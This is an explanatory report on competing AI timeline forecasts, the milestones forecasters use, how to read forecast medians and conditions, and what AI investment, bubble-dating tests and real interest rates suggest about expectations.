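# Competing Expectations About AI Timelines and What They Mean for Research Agendas

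## What the competing timelines are about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated milestone. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over future years, with some probability left for the milestone never arriving. Governments use timelines to judge how urgently to regulate, and researchers use them to choose between work that could produce results next year and work that would take a decade. Whether a timeline counts as short or long depends on when it was written. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, a short timeline meant roughly ten to twenty years. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in about that time.

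People disagree about timelines partly because they have different events in mind. They tend to confuse three expectations: that the money now going into AI will bring large gains or losses, that businesses will build AI into their operations, and that AI systems will do work, including research, without people.

### Money, business and agents

The expectation about money covers roughly the next few years and comes mostly from investors and financial analysts. They want to know whether AI companies and their suppliers will earn enough to repay what they are spending. This can be settled without defining intelligence. Profits that catch up with the spending would show that the optimists were right, and falling share prices, write-downs and abandoned data centres would show that they were wrong.

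The spending does carry some information about technology, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an implicit forecast, since Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure in the expectation of very capable systems. (The paper is a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the prose and the researchers checked it.) This forecast is hard to interpret, because a company may spend out of fear that a rival will build such systems first, whatever it believes about dates, and because the firms that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions.

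Economists are more likely to talk about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the changes people must make to their work before they benefit. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff has adopted AI only in a limited sense. The relevant prediction is that firms will reorganise around the technology over years or decades, until the effect appears in productivity, wages or employment across a whole economy. User counts are weak evidence of this, and national statistics are much better.

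The expectation about autonomous agents comes mainly from the heads of AI companies and from small forecasting groups. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The degree of autonomy varies a great deal, so forecasters have to state how much they mean. The strong form of the prediction is that agents will take over AI research. If an AI company could lose its research staff and continue its research at the same pace, the prediction would have come true, although outsiders might not find out for some time.

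### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that are often conflated in forecasts. A capability exists when an AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when companies build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Social transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

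Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Both predictions may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist when society will change. A fifteen-year gap would not be unusual historically, since productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. But they warn against assuming a similar gap for AI, because suppliers can deliver software over the internet almost instantly and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself.

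Anyone who has to act on a forecast needs to know which stage it describes. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it, so safety and security measures have to keep pace with capability. Labour and education policy can wait longer, because economic change leaves more time to observe it. In RAND's 2024 war games about AGI, players' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

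Forecasts about agents mostly concern capability, and forecasts about business concern deployment and what follows it. Investment does not fit any one stage, because share prices depend on what buyers believe about all of them, as well as on interest rates and guesses about which companies will profit.

### The milestones

RAND defines AGI as AI that equals or beats people at most economically valuable work, in many different fields. The definition doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most", and a system could meet it without ever choosing a goal for itself. Other forecasters use different thresholds. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, sets his at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

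Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud, but as the mist thickens they can't say which step took them into it. On this view, the term "AGI" is useful while AGI is far off but too imprecise once it is near. Ord thinks it is already near; early in 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems should count as AGI.

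Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point when the same holds for every occupation. Researchers date full automation about seventy years later, even though the two sound nearly identical. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly explain that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but suggest that some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction. An older survey set a far lower bar for "high-level machine intelligence", defining it as AI that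 can carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

Transformative AI is a milestone defined by its consequences. It means AI that changes growth or living standards on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or that threatens human survival. Ord's version is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term AGI and uses narrower milestones instead. Two concern AI research and two concern cognitive work in general. The tests below come from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress. "Compute" is computing power, and "research taste" is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

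| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | In a present-day AI project, with 5% of its compute, AIs alone are as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI | With 1% of the compute, the AI matches the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the project's best; it must also pass the Automated Coder test |
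| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI ahead of the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional | It could do the same remote jobs at that level |

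The coding milestone is a little weaker than its name suggests. It depends on which of two losses a company would rather take, so a company could reach it and still find its engineers worth their salaries.

Forecasters also track quantities that grow gradually. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a professional five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

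Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. High uplift does not necessarily produce much acceleration. If new ideas are getting harder to find, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the extra automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

A post on the blog Multiplier suggests that "timelines" should by default mean when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach particular capabilities. It suggests that each person then weight those years by leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be true.

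### Agents on sale and agents that replace researchers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is good evidence that agents have already arrived in the sense of being useful enough to pay for, but it reveals little about whether a company could do without the people who give agents their tasks.

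OpenAI makes this distinction in its own targets. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) argues that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, while people still decide what needs doing, so it does not mean that OpenAI has three artificial researchers for each human one. The ratio could rise to thirty without any agent having picked a research question, and picking good questions is a large part of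 what the Superhuman AI researcher milestone requires.

### How to read a forecast

Many forecasts reach the public as a single year, which can be, for example, the median or the mode of the forecast. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. For AI, the mode is usually earlier than the median, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but may be delayed for decades, which gives the distribution a long tail on the late side.

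Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for example, forecast when AI would be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that the most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by 2028. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who grasps this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that slightly undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five.

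In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. That was their most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. When the group released a new model at the end of the year, several newspapers overstated the change in its forecast by comparing the old most likely year with the new model's central estimate, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Some of the newspapers had also mistaken a colleague's settings in the model for Kokotajlo's own.

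A forecast may also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. The survey question about high-level machine intelligence included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", but the question about full automation did not. Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group concedes that it was unclear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had assumed this while its supporting documents implied the opposite.

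Assuming that nobody intervenes can make a forecast's date much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody intervenes. A reader accepts that estimate but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown severe enough to rule 2030 out. The reader's probability should then be 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, which puts their median after 2030. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give dates years apart because one of them expects governments to act.

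### Why the order is loose

The three expectations, which people roughly sort into near, medium and long term, need not come true in that order. A crash could come in the middle of rapid technical progress, since investors can be right about what AI will do and still have paid too much or backed the wrong company. Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035 from a different set of leading firms, after a burst bubble has eliminated those that overextended themselves. But a crash could also slow technical progress, because training new models is expensive. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit among the things that could bring on another "AI winter", a long lull in research progress.

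Automated research could likewise come before most firms have finished adopting much weaker tools. Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and puts its median at ten years. Alexander's median time from the same starting point to AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten is four years. So in most of the futures Astral Codex Ten describes, superhuman AI exists while offices are still adopting weaker tools. These are one person's guesses, with the spread of the personal computer as a rough guide for the diffusion figure, and Alexander allows that a superintelligent system might organise its own adoption very fast. Still, the scenario is coherent, and Sarma and colleagues note that it worries some people because, if progress speeds up inside laboratories while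 the economy hardly changes, outsiders will see little of it until a company decides to release something.

### Three types of forecaster

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three types. They are idealised, and plenty of people hold a mixture.

Scaling maximalists expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s from more computing power, modest improvements to current methods, and AI that helps to build its successors. RAND gives Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as its example. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and has said that it could come as early as 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a description of powerful AI as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Redwood, which works on AI safety, thought Anthropic's prediction of early 2027 was unlikely to come true.

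Paradigm-shift advocates accept that deep learning, the method behind today's models, is part of the route to AGI, but think AGI will require new ideas as well as more computing power. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, holds that models that produce text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. He proposes systems that would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Other advocates' estimates range from the 2030s to the 2050s and beyond.

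Economic sceptics doubt that capable AI will transform the economy quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that organisations, regulation and the physical world will hold back the effects of AI however capable it becomes. These sceptics put economic transformation in the 2040s or later, though some of them may have quite short timelines for the technology itself. An economic sceptic could accept Amodei's date for powerful AI and still expect the labour statistics to look ordinary for years afterwards.

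## Investment, valuations and tests for a bubble

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets) in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts that at 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and more in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing business, which also sells plenty of non-AI computing.

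The companies can no longer comfortably fund all this from their own earnings. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, along with $152 billion of leases that have yet to start and other obligations.

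The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. In a typical off-balance-sheet deal, a separate legal entity borrows the money and builds the data centre, while the hyperscaler promises to rent it or guarantees the debt. Someone who reads only the hyperscaler's balance sheet can miss the obligation.

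AI share prices swung sharply in the autumn. In one week in mid-November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value. They had regained part of it by 26 November, when the Bank of England issued a warning. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judges that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others.

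In a "circular" deal, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker books a sale that its own money paid for. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also notes that circular deals make it hard to gauge real demand for AI.

The Bank of England attributes the volatility partly to uncertainty about how fast companies can build data centres and how much they will earn from AI. It also notes that AI capabilities kept growing during the same months. The fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence that the technology has stalled.

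### What would make it a bubble

A bubble exists when prices have become detached from any plausible estimate of future earnings. Prices that have merely risen fast may be right. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split the price of an asset into two parts:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, which is what the asset's future payments to its owners are worth today. B is the amount people pay above F because they expect to resell the asset for more.

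Nobody can observe F, and small changes in assumptions can change estimates of it a lot. If a share will pay its owner $1 next year, investors require a return of 8%, and the payments then grow by 3% a year forever, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $20. If the payments grow by 5% a year instead, it is worth about $33. Two investors whose long-term growth forecasts differ by two percentage points can therefore disagree about whether a price of $30 is a bubble. Wang and Chen concede that their own framework has this problem too. An analyst who finds a share overpriced may have the wrong model of its value.

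A buyer who knows that a share is overpriced will still hold it if B, the excess in its price, is likely to grow fast enough. On average, B has to grow at the return investors require. If it might burst, it has to grow faster while it survives, to make up for the risk. For illustration, if the required return is 8% and B has a 20% chance each year of falling to zero, it must grow by 1.08 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 35%, in every year when it does not burst. Earnings rarely keep up that pace for long, which is why statisticians look for bubbles in prices that grow explosively.

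### Dating a bubble from share prices

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied a test of this sort to twelve large technology and semiconductor companies. It belongs to a family of "date-stamping" tests, which give a bubble a start date and an end date using nothing but the price history. It works like this:

1. Fit an equation in which today's price equals a constant, plus δ times yesterday's price, plus some corrections for recent movements and a random shock. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to an average. If δ is exactly 1, it wanders with no such tendency. If δ is above 1, it grows explosively, with each rise tending to lead to a larger one.
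2. Estimate δ from an initial stretch of data. Then add one more day and estimate it again, and so on to the end of the data.
3. Each time, multiply the number of days so far, n, by the estimate of δ minus 1.
4. Date the start of the bubble to the first day on which this statistic rises above log(n)/10, provided that it stays there for about two months.
5. Date the end to the first day on which it falls below log(n)/2 and stays there for a month.

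After 1,000 trading days, the threshold for the start of a bubble is about 0.69, so an estimated δ of 1.0007 is enough to cross it. Sarkar and Wells found this threshold by simulating price series without a bubble and noting the level that only a tenth of them exceeded. For the end of a bubble, they simulated series that contained one, because a price that has been growing explosively behaves differently. The threshold for the end is five times as high, so by this test a share can leave a bubble while it is still growing fast enough to have entered one.

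Changing volatility is the main difficulty. The standard version of the test, which Phillips, Wu and Yu published in 2011, assumes that the typical size of daily shocks stays the same. AI shares have calm and volatile periods, and a volatile period can look like explosive growth. For example, the older test finds a bubble in Nvidia between June and November 2023, which Sarkar and Wells regard as a false alarm. They assume only that average volatility settles at a stable level as the data accumulate, without modelling how it changes. They prove that the test statistic then behaves predictably, and set their thresholds using simulations in which volatility varies.

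For 2022–2026, the older test finds bubbles in eleven of the twelve companies, while the new one finds them in six: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. The new test finds none in Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla or ASML for the period as a whole, though Meta and ASML had brief episodes. Three bubbles were still under way when the data ended in spring 2026. TSMC's had begun in September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's in October. Tesla had an earlier bubble, from June 2020 to March 2021.

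Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. The same method dates the index's dot-com bubble from April 1995 to September 2000. So, as of the spring, the present boom had produced explosive prices in some companies but not in the market as a whole.

The Nvidia result calls for caution, partly because the paper dates the bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 in its text but from January to August 2024 in its charts. In this test, "collapse" means only that explosive growth has stopped. Nvidia's shares reached about $147 in November 2024, after the collapse on either set of dates, so an investor who sold on the signal would have missed further gains. The method also allows only one bubble per stock, so it could not have detected a second one at Nvidia.

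The test also misses some bubbles, especially those that start later. In simulations it detected about 97% of the bubbles that began a fifth of the way through the data, but only about 65% of those that began halfway through. When Sarkar and Wells estimated δ for the whole 2022–2026 period, only Micron's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1.

The test's most serious limitation is that it doesn't use earnings data. Micron makes a type of memory that AI chips need and that has become scarce. If its profits are growing explosively, its share price should be too. Wang and Chen therefore recommend running these tests on ratios such as price to sales, rather than on price alone.

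### Seven layers of the AI economy

Wang and Chen think it is a mistake to ask whether "AI" as a whole is a bubble, because a chip maker with enormous sales and a start-up with none have little in common as investments. They divide the AI economy into seven layers and propose five checks for each. The checks are how much a company really depends on AI, what it is worth under several scenarios, whether its prices show explosive growth, whether hype (news coverage, mentions in earnings calls, new share issues) is rising faster than earnings, and whether the capital expenditure can pay for itself.

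They would add a second price test to the one above. It fits a curve to prices that rise faster than exponentially, with swings that come closer together as a crash approaches. The curve is hard to fit reliably, and the test produces false alarms.

They have not run any of these tests. Their verdicts, from May 2026, are judgements based on other people's evidence, and they give no separate verdict for two of the layers.

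| Layer | What supports prices | What could go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales, high margins, scarce supply | Customers over-order during shortages; a few buyers account for most demand | Strongest case against a bubble, but prices may assume that scarcity will last |
| Cloud platforms | Existing business customers, strong balance sheets | Companies spend to defend their position and earn low returns | In between |
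| Data centres and power | Shortage of sites and grid connections | Overbuilding; loans that outlast the chips | Speculative projects look bubble-like |
| Foundation models (the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents) | Fast-growing use and revenue | High running costs, price competition, opaque private deals | Highly valued private companies look bubble-like |
| Applications | Automation of particular kinds of work | Customers can easily switch | Widest range of outcomes; companies with thin profits look bubble-like |
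| Agents | Possible automation of whole processes | Unreliability, legal liability, security failures | No separate verdict |
| Venture-backed start-ups | Small chance of a huge success | High valuations without revenue | No separate verdict, though Wang and Chen expect private valuations to show more signs of a bubble |

Overall, they call AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics".

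Wang and Chen can be right that chip makers are the safest layer even though Sarkar and Wells found most of their bubbles there.

A chip maker's share price can grow explosively because its profits do. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in one quarter in early 2026, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. The companies that worry Wang and Chen most are mostly private, so they have no daily share price for a date-stamping test to use.

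### Being right too early

An investor who correctly predicts how much money AI will make can still lose everything by misjudging when it will make it. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% interest to build a data centre. It spends $6.5 billion on chips and other equipment that will last six years, and $3.5 billion on the building. Once customers arrive, the centre earns $4 billion a year for four years, after running costs. The lender adds unpaid interest to the debt. The numbers are illustrative, although the split between equipment and building and the six-year life match what Google reports for its own spending.

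| End of year | Debt if revenue starts in year two | Debt if revenue starts in year six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2 | $7.7 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 3 | $4.3 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 4 | $0.6 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 5 | None, with $3.3 billion left over | $14.7 billion |
| 6 | None | $11.9 billion |

If revenue starts in year two, the company pays off the debt in year five and keeps $3.3 billion. If revenue starts in year six, the company makes only one payment before its equipment wears out, and still owes $11.9 billion. Selling the building for what it cost would reduce that debt to $8.4 billion. Even if the equipment lasted long enough to earn all four years' revenue, interest would leave the company about $2 billion short. Few lenders would wait five years for a first payment, so the company would probably fail well before revenue began.

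A company that paid with its own money would also lose if profits arrived late, but it would have no lenders who could force it to close in year three, which is why the shift from cash to debt matters. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, included late profits among the risks of AI investment.

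The useful life of the chips matters nearly as much as the date. If new models or better chips made the equipment obsolete after three years instead of six, its cost per year of use would double, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Rapid technical progress, which most people would count as good news for AI investors, could cause this increase.

### Crashes and the spread of a technology

The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that booms and crashes are a regular part of how major technologies spread. In the first phase, which Perez calls installation, investors rush to fund the new technology and build its infrastructure before most businesses have worked out how to use it. Share prices rise much faster than profits and eventually crash. The deployment phase follows, often after governments have changed the rules. Investors become more cautious, and ordinary businesses reorganise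 around the existing infrastructure. On this theory, AI shares could crash after AI is built but before most of its economic benefits arrive, and the crash would not show that the technology had failed.

Railways fit the theory well. The British railway boom of the 1840s ended in a severe fall in share prices, but the track remained and other people ran trains on it. Similarly, the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s eventually proved useful, but too late for many of the investors who had paid for it.

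AI infrastructure is less durable than railways. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which should last between seven and forty years. If a slump lasted five years, the buildings and their power connections would survive it, but most of the chips would be near the end of their lives. An AI crash would therefore leave much less capacity for later users to buy cheaply than the railway crash did.

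The comparison with the dot-com boom is closer in some ways. The Bank of England judged in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that American share valuations were close to their most stretched since that bubble. But many dot-com companies had weak profits, whereas the largest AI suppliers have very large ones. The Nasdaq also passed the test it failed in the 1990s. The resemblance is probably strongest among AI start-ups and companies that borrow heavily to build data centres.

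Historical comparisons also suffer from selection bias, because people remember the booms that ended in disaster. Wang and Chen include cloud computing, whose leading companies had durable cash flows, in their list of earlier technology booms. They also cite research by Greenwood, Shleifer and You, which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices made a crash more likely but did not predict low returns on average.

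The economists Pástor and Veronesi offer another explanation for the pattern, in which investors behave rationally. In their model, investors are still learning how productive a new technology will be. At first the uncertainty concerns only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by holding many different shares. As the technology spreads, the whole economy comes to depend on it, and investors can no longer avoid the risk. They then demand a higher return, and prices fall. In hindsight this looks like a bubble, even though the technology succeeded and the prices were reasonable at the time.

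Neither theory gives a date for a crash, and neither implies that AI must have one.

### Spending as a forecast of AGI

Sarma and colleagues treat the spending as an implicit forecast partly because of its scale. Cyc, a hand-built database of knowledge and the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Four companies now expect to spend more than a thousand times that in one year.

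It is hard, though, to infer from this spending how likely companies think AGI is. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a company spends $200 billion purely on the chance of AGI and expects AGI to be worth $4 trillion to it. The spending makes sense if the company thinks it has a 5% chance of success. If it would also lose $4 trillion of existing business should a rival get there first, 2.5% is enough. Higher stakes, including the fear of falling behind, reduce the confidence a company needs to justify the same spending.

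The biggest spenders on AI are also among the boldest forecasters, so treating their forecasts and their spending as separate pieces of evidence means counting the same opinion twice. The problem gets worse when companies need to raise money from outsiders, because a bold forecast helps them do it.

Another objection in the RAND review is that a handful of very rich companies control most of the money and have few comparably attractive places to put it, so they might invest it in AI without being especially convinced. This objection was more persuasive in early 2025, when Sarma and colleagues' figure of $300 billion a year was current. Companies that have used up most of their free cash flow and are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars are no longer just looking for somewhere to put spare cash. But their lenders don't have to believe in AGI either, only that Google and Amazon will repay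 them.

The companies mostly justify the spending in more ordinary terms. Amazon told investors it believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in the third quarter.

The spending is good evidence that these companies expect demand for computing power to keep growing quickly for several years. That expectation is compatible with AGI in 2028, but also with AGI in 2045 and a very profitable cloud business in the meantime. Even if the spending doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, it could affect the date, because it pays for the computing power that researchers use to train and test new models. Interest rates may be more informative about AGI timelines, since they depend on the expectations of far more people.

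## What interest rates suggest investors expect

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year while prices rise by 3%, its real rate is about 2%. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post that long-term real rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and posted a new version in June 2026.

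The argument is that someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to go without things now in order to save, and may even want to borrow. Someone who expects everyone to be dead by then has little reason to save either. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more interest. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might make them more valuable.

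### The formula

In the standard economic model, the real rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, or how much less people value something because it comes a year later.
- δ is the annual risk of extinction.
- g is the expected annual growth of consumption, which is what people spend on goods and services.
- γ is risk aversion. It measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.
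- v is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

Suppose impatience is 1% and risk aversion is 2, with no extinction risk or uncertainty. If people expect growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 2 × 2%, or 5%. If they expect 10% growth, it is 21%. Adding a 2% annual risk of extinction would raise the rate to 23%.

Uncertainty lowers the rate because people who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution, since an extra dollar is worth most to them if they turn out to be poor. If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, its variance is 0.01, and the last term would lower the rate by two percentage points, back to 21%.

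The formula assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, and Chow and colleagues discuss cases where this might not hold. If people care only about how their spending compares with other people's, growth that benefits everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New products could also keep money valuable however rich people become. For example, someone who expects doctors to be able to reverse ageing by 2040 has a good reason to save until then. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. In these cases, the prospect of rapid growth might leave rates unchanged, although the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

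### Evidence from other countries

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with economists' ten-year growth forecasts, using surveys from 89 countries. Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are real rates. For other bonds, the researchers subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yield. They also made a rough correction for the risk that a government would default.

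When forecasters raised a country's expected growth by one percentage point, its ten-year real interest rate tended to rise by about half a point. Estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the type of bond, the measure of growth and the period over which changes were compared. All but one were statistically significant at the 5% level.

This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. In the example above, rates rise by two percentage points for every point of growth, so the jump from 2% to 10% growth adds sixteen points. If rates rose by only half a point for every point of growth, the same jump would add about four. We can't tell from the data which estimate is closer for such a large jump, because Chow and colleagues excluded any forecast that changed by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in growth forecasts also explained at most a tenth of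 the variation in rate changes.

The 2023 paper did not establish that expected growth causes higher rates. Its planned section on patents, which would have served as surprises about future growth, was unfinished. The December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, concludes that the effect is causal.

The evidence about extinction is less direct. Nobody can compare countries with different risks of human extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people expected the world to continue after their deaths, so they may not be a good guide to how people would behave if they expected everyone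 to die.

### Low rates in 2022 and higher rates since

In autumn 2021, the United Kingdom sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real rate of −2.4%. The US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not think transformative AI was likely within the next 30 to 50 years, whether it led to explosive growth or to extinction.

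Chow and colleagues argued that investors might be right, in which case people with short timelines should lengthen them, or wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise. They estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion to be made in the US Treasury market alone. The bet would pay off once other investors changed their minds, so people could profit without waiting for transformative AI or having to survive it.

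Rates have risen a lot since. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin did not take this as a sign that investors had come to expect transformative AI, because the rate was still within its historical range and central banks' fight against inflation probably explained most of the increase since the pandemic. Borrowing by AI companies was probably also raising rates, as heavy borrowing for any other purpose would.

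Real rates also moved a lot before AI was a plausible cause. Rachel (2025) describes three decades of decline followed by a sharp rise after the post-pandemic inflation. Ageing populations, longer retirements and slower population growth may all have affected rates during the decline. The level of rates on a given day is therefore a poor measure of small changes in investors' beliefs about AI.

### Bond yields around AI releases

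To get around this problem, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields moved when AI companies released new models. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity, so yields fall when prices rise. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It uses both ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds.

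On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began two or three weeks before a release, possibly because outside testers often see a model early.

Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release near that day.

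Many other things affected bonds in these years, so the researchers checked whether chance could explain the result. In a permutation test, they replaced the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and measured the change in yields again. They repeated this 5,000 times to see how often random dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. The test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which would be false if companies rush out models in response to one another. In a second test, they kept the spacing between releases but shifted the bond data up to 199 trading days backwards or forwards. This test could not include releases after early July 2025 because it needs bond data from long after each release.

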